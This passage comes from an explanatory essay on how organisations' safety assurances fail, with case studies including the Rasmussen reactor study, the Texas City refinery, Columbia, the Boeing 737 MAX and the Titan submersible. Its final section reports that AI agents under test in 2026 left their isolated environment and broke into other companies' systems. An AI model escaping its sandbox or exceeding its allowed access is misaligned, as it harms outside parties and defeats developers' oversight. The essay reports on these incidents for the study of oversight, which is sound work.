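| What to count | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents at US light-water reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Accidents at light-water reactors worldwide | 2 | 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 19% |
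| Major accidents at all power reactors | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Melted cores in those accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Accidents including three smaller melts | 6 | 20,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.06% |

The first row is the fairest test of the study, because Rasmussen's team analysed only American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. Defenders of the study exclude Chernobyl because it was a Soviet graphite reactor with a dangerous design flaw and no Western-style containment building. But Chernobyl belongs in any assessment of how safe nuclear power has been, since the Soviet authorities had also called their reactors safe.

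Fukushima can count as one accident or as three core melts. An estimate of how many cores will melt in future should count all three. But the three melts shared a cause, and the 0.4% in the table was calculated as if they were independent, so it overstates the evidence against the study. The last row adds partial melts at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. These damaged much less fuel, at reactors unlike those in the study, and two of them happened before the study was published.

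The estimated rate also depends on the end date, and people usually calculate it just after an accident, when it looks worst. In March 2011, three accidents in about 14,500 reactor-years gave a rate of one per 4,800 reactor-years, and the years since have lowered it to one per 6,700. Reactors may also have become safer. Two of the three accidents happened in roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years and only one in the 16,000 since. If the risk had been constant, the chance of at least two happening in that first fifth would be about 10%, so the improvement is plausible but unproven.

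Major accidents have therefore been about two and a half to four times as common as the study predicted, although there have been too few to rule out its figure. Even five melted cores would make the estimate too low by a factor of only five, compared with about 1,500 for NASA management's estimate for the shuttle.

The NRC's summary of the study, which compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites, was less careful than the analysis. A panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island. That accident involved a small coolant leak and operator mistakes, two dangers that Rasmussen's team had rightly emphasised.

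### When engineers get it right, or are too gloomy

Engineers have predicted the strength of aircraft wings much more accurately. US and European rules require a wing to withstand 150% of the greatest load expected in service. In 1995, Boeing bent the wings of a 777 test airframe until they broke, at 154%. When Airbus tested the A380 in 2006, the wing broke slightly below 150%, and Airbus strengthened the design. The engineers understood the materials well and could break a full-size wing before any passenger relied on one, whereas nobody can test a nuclear plant against a once-in-a-thousand-years tsunami in the same way.

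Estimates can also be far too pessimistic. According to a 1989 article in IEEE Spectrum, General Electric calculated for NASA that the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home was below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that the number would do irreparable harm and ended the work. NASA then succeeded on six of seven attempts, and the crew of the failed attempt, Apollo 13, also got home. If the chance of success had been 5% each time, the probability of six or more successes would have been about one in ten million.

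A risk estimate can be too high or too low, but the assurances that organisations choose to publish are more likely to overstate safety, because an organisation can keep an alarming estimate private. NASA did this with General Electric's figure, and TEPCO did it for nearly three years with its tsunami estimate.

### What an assurance is worth

An assurance is useful evidence only if a safe organisation is more likely to give it than a dangerous one. Suppose one operator in ten is dangerous. If 95% of safe operators and 90% of dangerous ones can get a response plan approved, approval lowers the probability that an operator is dangerous only from 10% to 9.5%, even if the plan is long, expensive and honestly written. If 90% of safe operators but only 20% of dangerous ones would pass a full-scale drill, passing lowers the probability from 10% to 2.4%.

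An assurance is more credible when it rests on a test the organisation could have failed. A numerical estimate helps if the organisation also states which events would count against it, as the arguments over whether to count Chernobyl and the partial meltdowns show. The evidence should also come from the system as it runs now. Thirty years of Nimrod flights would have been far more reassuring if the aircraft, its fuel system and its workload had stayed the same.

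It also helps when an organisation admits what it hasn't solved. Haddon-Cave cites John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety specialists at the University of York, who think a safety case should argue that the risks are under control rather than that the system is safe, and should show where more work is needed. A reader who sees that 40% of the hazards are still open can ask about them. Outsiders likewise learn more from AI developers' safety commitments when these include unresolved risks.

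The people who know the system best should help write the assurance. Haddon-Cave wanted front-line crews and maintainers to have a major role, and wanted the ministry and armed services to stop outsourcing the work to industry. This would bring in practical knowledge, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to reach a convenient answer. The ministry's own team had rated the fire hazard as tolerable.

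Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would focus on managing risks instead of assuming safety. According to the UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by Britain's military aviation regulator, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name was one of the four it rejected.

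## How do cost, schedule and competition erode safety margins?

An organisation's assurance can be true at first and become false later, because people keep changing how they run the system. Many of those changes save money or time. Production pressure is the pressure from schedules, costs and competition to spend less time and money on safety. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known account of how this pressure erodes safety margins.

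### Rasmussen's three boundaries

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) represents the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries. Past the economic boundary, the organisation goes out of business. Past the workload boundary, the job demands more than the staff will accept. Past the safety boundary, people lose control of the process and an accident may follow.

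No procedure settles every detail of a job, so people constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. The variations that last are less random, because managers favour the cheaper ones and workers the ones that take less effort. Both preferences tend to move the work towards the safety boundary.

A manager can see the cost of a slow procedure in the monthly accounts, and a worker feels the effort the same day. Neither can easily see how close the work has come to an accident, especially when the system has several layers of defence. If someone skips one check, the others still hold and nothing happens. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to decay systematically when the pressure to save money dominates. How much one person can safely skip also depends on what people in other departments have already skipped, which that person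 usually doesn't know.

Rasmussen's main illustration is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open on 6 March 1987 and capsized, killing 193 people. His diagram of the accident includes a shipyard that had added heavy equipment, truck companies that routinely overloaded their vehicles, and staff who let too many passengers aboard. Operations managers had moved the ship to a port with a different kind of berth and put its crew under time pressure. Nobody making these decisions could see their combined effect. Rasmussen thought that preventing the final mistake in such cases would probably only have delayed the accident until somebody made a different one.

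That claim is hard to test. The model has no units, so nobody can measure how far a ferry company is from the safety boundary, and almost any accident can be explained afterwards as a migration towards it. Rasmussen also listed Chernobyl among the accidents that resulted from "an aggressive, competitive environment", a description that fits a Soviet power station poorly. But Soviet managers had deadlines and production targets, so the model can still apply without competition.

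It also explains why a wider margin may not last. Rasmussen gives the example of drivers with anti-lock brakes, who can use up the extra margin by driving faster. He thought safety campaigns worked only while somebody kept them going. He preferred to show people where the safety boundary is and let them practise recovering near it. He argued that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin that shrinks unpredictably under pressure.

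### Dekker and drift

Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a guide to the paper, describes Rasmussen's model as the basis for the later idea of drift into failure. Safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed that idea in a 2011 book, arguing that organisations often reach disaster through a long series of small changes that each seemed reasonable to the people who made them. They compare each change with current practice instead of the original design, so nobody considers the combined effect.

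One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A large screw that moved part of the tail had worn out for lack of grease. In 1985, the airline's schedule had mechanics grease it about every 700 flight hours. The airline lengthened the interval to 1,000 hours, then 1,200, then 1,600, and in 1996 to about 2,550. No single step added more than 60%, but the final interval was more than three and a half times the original.

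NASA's engineers knew that eroded O-rings departed from the shuttle's design, but at Alaska Airlines each new maintenance interval became the standard once the regulator approved it. An auditor checking the work against the schedule would have found nothing wrong with the interval. Airlines have good reasons to lengthen intervals in small steps, because some parts wear more slowly than their designers expected, but this is dangerous when nobody measures the wear before each extension.

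### When a delay doesn't pay

In Dekker's account, nobody intends to take more risk. But a firm may also take a risk deliberately because other people will bear most of the harm. Suppose a delay would cost a firm $10 million and cut the probability of an accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would do $5 billion of harm, of which the firm would pay $500 million. The delay is then worth

- 1% × $500 million = $5 million to the firm
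- 1% × $5 billion = $50 million to society as a whole

Society would gain five times what the delay costs, but the firm would recover only half the cost, so it doesn't delay. The delay would be worthwhile for the firm only if it had to pay at least $1 billion of the harm, or 20%. Courts and legislators can raise the firm's share, but only up to the value of its assets. If the firm has $100 million in assets, the delay is worth at most $1 million to it, however strict the law is.

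Competition can make the delay more expensive. Suppose $8 million of the $10 million is business the firm would lose to a rival that doesn't wait. If a regulator makes both firms wait, neither takes business from the other, and each loses only $2 million for a $5 million benefit. Both firms would be better off under the rule, although neither would wait on its own.

This arithmetic assumes that the firm knows the probabilities and that its managers act in its interest. Neither was true at BP's refinery in Texas City.

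### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at a BP refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without draining any. The level indicator showed the liquid falling, and the separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid overflowed through the relief valves into a drum whose stack opened into the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15 contractors in and around office trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

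The control board operator was nearly a single point of oversight. BP had not assigned the second board operator that a staffing review had recommended for start-ups, and no qualified supervisor was present. The unit's operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. In more than three-quarters of start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the indicator's range. Nobody had reported these cases and none had led to an explosion, which fits Rasmussen's account of a defence that decays unnoticed.

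Cost-cutting had started under the refinery's previous owner, Amoco. Annual maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999. After Amoco merged with BP, BP's chief executive told business units to cut cash costs by at least 25%. One refinery manager thought this was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to carry it out in full. Texas City came close to the target, partly by cutting inspection staff, training courses and fire drills. In late 2004, BP's refining leadership asked for another 25% cut, and the Texas City manager got less than half of that money restored.

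Competitive pressure on the Texas City refinery came mainly through a consultancy's comparisons with similar plants. These showed that the refinery spent more on maintenance than its peers, so in 2004 its managers set a goal of closing the 25% gap. The same consultancy ranked it 79th of 82 American refineries for the share of time its equipment was available to run. The refinery was probably spending more because its equipment kept breaking. Its maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, and a significant part of the increase went on unplanned shutdowns and failures. The comparison included no measure of process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions rather than falls and other accidents to individual workers.

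Managers had little personal reason to fill that gap. Cost counted for 50% of the refinery's bonus scheme and safety for 10%, and the only safety measure in 2003 and 2004 was the rate of recordable injuries. That rate excludes deaths, so the deaths of three workers at the refinery in 2004 did not lower the score. The refinery reported its lowest injury rate ever that year, even though spills and leaks had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

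The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety at all five of its American refineries. Injury rates can easily fall while the risk of an explosion does not, because seat belts and handrails prevent common injuries but do nothing to stop a tower from overfilling, and explosions are too rare to affect the figures in most years. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a BP safety executive said that senior managers had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because the injury rates had improved.

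People at the refinery were much more worried. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's own safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

### Did the budget cuts cause the explosion?

A BP spokesman told Oil & Gas Journal, in *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, that the company's own inquiry had not identified earlier budget decisions as a critical factor or an immediate cause of the blast. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel concluded that BP had not always provided enough money for safety projects, but it did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever withheld money intentionally.

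BP's answer doesn't settle whether budget pressure contributed to the explosion, because a budget is never the immediate cause of one. Some failures had little to do with cost, since BP could have put the trailers somewhere else. The clearest link to cost is the drum, a 1950s design. A flare would have contained the liquid and burned off the vapour safely, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that budget pressure had influenced several decisions not to install one.

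The cuts look like a bad financial decision even for BP. Between 1998 and 1999, the refinery reduced its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by $33 million. The explosion caused financial losses of more than $1.5 billion. If BP bore most of that, saving $33 million was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of such an accident by less than about 2.2 percentage points. The refinery could also afford to spend more, as it made a profit of over $1 billion in 2004. But its managers were watching a measure that made the refinery appear to be getting safer.

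Frequent changes of management made this worse, because a manager who expects to leave within a year gets the credit for a cut and will probably be gone if equipment fails as a result. Texas City had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003. The consultants observed that managers found it more acceptable to save on maintenance because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch".

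By 2025, companies and agencies had carried out 25 of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 26 recommendations to its satisfaction, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). But in 2022, a fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five refineries that Baker's panel had criticised. The Board's report on that fire referred back to Texas City, according to its *Investigation Digest* (2025).

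### Columbia

Although NASA has no shareholders, it lost a second shuttle under similar pressure. Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. According to the accident report, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the foam breached the panels that protect the wing from the heat of re-entry.

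Foam had been hitting shuttles since the programme began, and engineers had come to treat the damage as a repair job between flights. In October 2002, two launches before Columbia's final flight, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters on mission STS-112. NASA was then trying to finish Node 2, a connecting section of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had given managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) concluded that this goal encouraged managers to keep flying after the STS-112 strike.

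The day after Columbia's launch, analysts saw the foam strike on film but could not tell how much damage it had done. Engineers and a manager made three requests for images of the wing in orbit, which the military could have provided. None led to a picture, partly because managers found that nobody had made a formal request through the mission's chain of command. Spaceflight Now reported that the accident investigation board also counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

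The engineers needed pictures to prove that the wing was damaged, but managers saw no need for pictures without proof of danger. The board recognised this as a reversal of the burden of proof, like the one on the night before Challenger's launch.

The schedule's role in this is less clear. CAIB says the engineers' concerns lost out to managers' belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle and to the need to stay on schedule. The belief explains more of what happened during the flight, because taking a picture would hardly have delayed anything. But the schedule gave managers a reason to keep believing that foam was harmless. If they had accepted that it could destroy a shuttle, they would have had to ground the others until somebody fixed the tank, and they would have missed the date for Node 2.

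Images might also have helped save the crew. The board described two risky options, a rescue by a second shuttle and a repair in orbit, that might have brought the astronauts home. According to Spaceflight Now, the board considered NASA's management practices as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

Accident investigations like these can't show whether commercial pressure makes accidents more common overall. American nuclear power provides a better test. Starting in the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's power reactors to independent companies that had to compete on price. Hausman (2011), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, writes that some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety, while others expected them to manage the plants better.

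The economist Catherine Hausman measured how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold and subtracted the change at the reactors they kept, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new federal rule. It assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the sales. Her measures included fires, serious enforcement action by the regulator, and unplanned events that could lead to an accident.

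The published version, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014), found that safety improved after the sales. Hausman's summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014), says more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. The caution is sensible because, as she acknowledges in the version on the LSE (2014) blog, unsafe events are rare and the individual estimates are noisy. Suppose 50 reactors have an average of one fire each per decade. Even if the risk stays the same, the total number of fires in two successive decades will differ by ten or more about one time in three.

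Hausman's explanation is that plant managers in a competitive market gain from avoiding safety incidents. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour, each day of an unplanned shutdown costs its owner $960,000. Under price regulation, a utility could often pass such costs on to its customers. The new owners also kept their reactors running for more of the year, so higher output and better safety apparently went together.

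The study is much weaker evidence about meltdowns. Neither group of plants had one, and US law limits what an owner has to pay after one. Hausman's measures are much more closely tied to the risk of a serious accident than BP's injury rate was, because a fire or an unplanned shutdown can lead to one. But an owner could prevent most of these events to protect its income and still save money by skimping on a flood wall that it would probably never need. The same federal regulator inspected both groups, so the result also can't show how competitive owners would behave without a regulator.

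### Airlines in financial trouble

Research on airlines has given mixed results. The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with more accidents and incidents, especially at smaller carriers. An earlier study by Devra Golbe, which covered fewer years, had found no significant link. Bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, so Rose's result doesn't prove that a shortage of money made airlines less safe. After Congress deregulated American airlines in 1978, fares fell and so did the rate of fatal accidents, whereas Rasmussen's model might suggest that competition would make airlines less safe.

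Rose's and Hausman's findings are compatible because the danger in Rose's data comes from being short of money, not from wanting more profit. The new reactor owners wanted more profit and could afford to invest to get it. An airline close to bankruptcy may want to avoid accidents just as much but have no cash for maintenance. It also has less to lose, like the firm with $100 million in assets.

### When profit and safety part

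Owners have the strongest financial reason to invest in safety when an unsafe plant soon becomes unreliable and they pay for the lost production, as when a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. Profit gives them little reason to do so when the accident is rare, when most of the harm falls on other people, or when the costs come after the responsible manager has moved on. The same owner can therefore have a strong financial reason to replace a worn pump but a weak one to prepare for a once-in-a-thousand-years flood.

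Unreliable equipment at BP's Texas City refinery was costing the company money, but managers still tried to spend less on maintenance. Better performance measures might have helped them. Until 2003, the bonus formula included the share of process-safety tasks the refinery finished on time. BP then removed that measure, and the share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process-safety manager blamed the change in the formula.

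But people who are paid for low accident numbers can also lower them by not reporting accidents. The refinery's 2005 safety plan noted that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. After a fire in 2004, BP's investigators had concluded that the refinery's incentives might encourage people to hide mistakes. A bonus for completed inspections and repairs carries less of this risk, if somebody checks the equipment as well as the paperwork.

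## What happens when the checker depends on the organisation it checks?

A person who checks equipment as well as paperwork usually needs something from the organisation that owns both. It may pay him, give him the records, explain the technology to him or decide what happens to his objections. He can therefore depend on it for money, information, expertise or authority, and each kind of dependence can weaken his check even if nobody offers a bribe or tells a lie. A surveyor who inspects new houses for a builder might depend on the builder in all four ways:

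- Money. The builder chooses and pays the surveyor. Suppose ten surveyors are all honest but differ in how strict they are. If the builder keeps dropping whoever fails the most houses, after a few years only the lenient ones still have the work, although none of them has changed his standards.
- Information. The surveyor sees the finished walls, but only the builder has photographs of what is behind them. The builder hands over everything the rules require, which doesn't include the damp patch a plasterer noticed.
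- Expertise. The roof uses a new material that only the builder's engineers understand, so the surveyor asks them whether it is safe and writes down their answer.
- Authority. The surveyor finds a crack and reports it, but the builder's sales manager decides whether to delay the sale.

Removing one kind of dependence leaves the others. A government inspector with a secure salary doesn't need the company's money, but he may need its engineers to explain the machine, and his own superiors may side with the company. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, were in roughly that position when Boeing developed the 737 MAX.

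### How MCAS became more powerful

To compete with Airbus's A320neo, Boeing put larger engines on the 737, which dates from 1967, and called the new version the 737 MAX. The engines and their position made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for that angle.

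The fullest account of the design is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and 191 options, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have "a greater certification and training impact".

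The original MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when a second kind of sensor registered strong g-forces. In March 2016, Boeing extended the system to low speeds, where g-forces are weaker. It dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger a system that moved the stabiliser about four times as far and could act again after the pilot had corrected it.

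Hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the change until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In 2022 a jury found the Boeing pilot who had made the request not guilty of fraud. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis for the stronger version. The chief project engineer who had approved that version later said he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

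Boeing was counting on pilots to deal with a malfunction of MCAS, though most airline pilots had never heard of the system. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds, but in a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten and called the result "catastrophic". The final version of MCAS took just under ten seconds to move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds would have to undo less than half of that movement, while one who took ten would have to undo all of it.

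### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, who check designs on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The representatives noticed problems. In 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot. Boeing's test pilots and other colleagues discounted those concerns. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require them to.

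If each of the four had independently had a 50% chance of telling the FAA, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been about 6%. Their silence is easier to explain by their shared employer and disclosure rules.

Pay and career prospects may also have mattered. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision.

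Boeing did not pay the FAA's own engineers, but FAA managers could overrule them. According to the committee's staff, managers did so to support Boeing's business interests in disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the lightning protection on Boeing's 787. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of employees in the FAA's certification service thought too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Barkett and colleagues, who see a similar arrangement at AI developers, argue that the FAA's trust in Boeing had replaced independent verification after decades of mostly successful collaboration.

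### Between the two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off the power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had switched it off. The next day, a new crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing this. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

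Lion Air shared the blame. Its mechanic had offered photographs as proof of the repair, but Indonesian investigators found that they showed a different aircraft. Boeing had also known for over a year that a cockpit alert, meant to tell crews when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. It had told neither the FAA nor the airlines, and planned to fix the alert in 2020.

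About a week after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings, and the FAA issued an emergency directive. Neither document named MCAS, although an FAA draft had. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it, but did not publish the message. On 27 November, it assured the public that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges by the US securities regulator that it had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. It did not admit or deny the charges.

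In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the Boeing 737 MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with over 2,900 deaths. It still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it did not have the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

The estimate may have seemed to leave enough time for a fix. If 5,000 aircraft eventually flew for 30 years each, 15 crashes would mean one per 10,000 aircraft-years. Roughly 300 MAXs were in service for the little over four months between the two crashes, or about 110 aircraft-years, so the FAA's figure implied only about a 1% chance of a second crash in that period. But the first crash had come after fewer than 200 aircraft-years. Although one crash is weak evidence about a rate, it was a good reason to suspect that the true risk was much higher than the estimate. A year later, the FAA's head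 of aviation safety told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had again given false readings, and MCAS had activated four times. The crew switched off the power to the stabiliser, as Boeing's bulletin advised, but could not move the stabiliser by hand and apparently switched the power back on. American and French investigators thought the crew's handling of the engines and controls had contributed to the crash. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

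### The Titan submersible

Unlike Boeing, which had to satisfy a regulator, the American company OceanGate avoided nearly all outside checks on Titan, the submersible it used to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded during a dive, killing all five people on board. WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO* reports that they included Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive, who had designed the vessel and was piloting it.

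Deep-diving submersibles usually have spherical hulls of steel or titanium, but the hull of OceanGate's Titan was a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, engineers would normally put full-scale models of such a hull through hundreds or possibly thousands of pressure cycles. OceanGate's two one-third-scale models failed at 3,000 and 3,300 metres, short of the Titanic's depth of about 3,800 metres. The company then changed its manufacturing method and built the full-size hull without testing a model made the new way. It tested that hull four times, at depths of up to 4,250 metres. These tests showed that Titan could reach the Titanic, but not how many times it could do so safely.

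To make up for this, OceanGate fitted sensors to detect the sound of breaking carbon fibres and warn the crew in time to surface. But surfacing and getting everyone out could take three and a half hours, and nobody had established how much warning there would be before the hull failed. Rush set all the alert thresholds himself and was completely opposed to an audible alarm, according to The Jerusalem Post. On 15 July 2022, people inside heard a loud bang while Titan was surfacing, and strain readings from a dive four days later suggested damage. OceanGate did not inspect the hull thoroughly and left Titan outdoors for the winter.

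The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) calls the deaths preventable. It mainly blames OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and also cites a toxic workplace culture and an ineffective federal process for whistleblowers. According to Courthouse News, investigators found that the company used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. David Lochridge, OceanGate's former director of marine operations, testified that the company fired him after he raised concerns.

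Classification societies are private bodies that inspect vessels against technical standards. OceanGate never had one classify Titan, and no regulator in the countries where it operated required it to. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes the investigators as saying that Rush claimed such societies impeded innovation. Titan also wasn't registered in any country. Canada's transport department knew Titan was operating from St John's but didn't know it was unregistered.

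gCaptain quotes the Coast Guard's finding that OceanGate used "intimidation tactics", allowances for scientific operations and its good reputation to evade scrutiny. But weak rules made this easier. NTSB (2025) criticised US regulations and voluntary guidance as well as the company's engineering and its analysis of the hull data. According to The Maritime Executive, Titan would have faced more inspection if the Coast Guard had treated it as a passenger vessel for hire. In April 2026, Canada's transport department published requirements for passenger submersibles, but in a bulletin that it cannot enforce.

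Rush was risking his own life, which suggests he believed Titan was safe. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that OceanGate's idea of what was dangerous largely reflected his worldview. Experts who disagreed with him met resistance, and some left. By 2023, the company lacked expertise in engineering and marine operations. Making a decision-maker share the danger does little good if he badly underestimates it and nobody can overrule him.

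### The case for delegation

Regulators could not easily do all the checking themselves. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. If every activity took the same amount of work, the FAA would have to do nearly 17 times as much to take over all of them. It would also need experts in the newest designs, most of whom work for the manufacturers. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate work for the same reason.

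The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and flying has become much safer in that time. In the two decades before the MAX crashes, deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95%. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in more than 90 million flights.

This record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not that delegation made it safer, because training, navigation and engines also improved. The FAA's current system, which gives manufacturers broader powers, took full effect only in 2009. Airliners often fly for 25 years, so most of those flights probably used designs that the FAA certified under earlier arrangements. Boeing developed both the 787 and the MAX under the current system, and the FAA had to ground both. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined only Boeing's programme, so its findings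 can't show whether delegation worked better at other manufacturers.

The kind of work the FAA delegated to Boeing seems to matter more than the amount. Boeing handled 87% of the MAX's certification tasks, less than the 94% typical of the four manufacturers in 2018, so the amount probably wasn't decisive. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and stay directly involved in new or safety-critical designs. MCAS was both, but neither Boeing nor the FAA classified it as safety-critical. The FAA relied on Boeing for the information it needed to decide which systems deserved its attention.

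Boeing had also built a version of MCAS for the Air Force's KC-46 tanker that compared two angle sensors, so the company knew how to avoid relying on one. The Air Force may have got the safer design because it employs its own engineers and test pilots, though a single comparison can't establish that.

### What has changed since 2020

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower the pilot. Pilots also have to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had tried hard to avoid.

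A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical flight functions without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical system, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. It also approves each representative and assigns them advisers within the agency. Supervisors who interfere with the representatives' work can face fines.

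The law addressed information and authority more than money, and manufacturers still pay the representatives. In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its representatives had reduced opportunities for retaliation. But the panel thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and layoff rankings.

In 2019, the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. This did not prevent an accident in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Boeing's workers had removed the panel during production and put it back without its four bolts. The cabin wall hid the missing bolts, and Boeing had no record of the removal. Although the FAA issued the final certificate, it still depended on Boeing's records for anything its inspectors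 couldn't see.

In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, alternating weeks with the agency. If the FAA records the defects each side finds, it can compare Boeing's inspections with its own on nearly identical aircraft.

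## What went wrong in the AI test incidents of 2026?

Boeing had to satisfy a federal agency, but Booth (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that no law governs how securely AI developers must run unreleased models on their own computers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as running commands, instead of only answering questions. The agents left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed break-ins during tests that a single outside contractor oversaw.

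The immediate damage was limited, but the incidents are useful evidence about oversight because OpenAI's staff had several chances to step in and the company has published the dates.

### How an isolated test works

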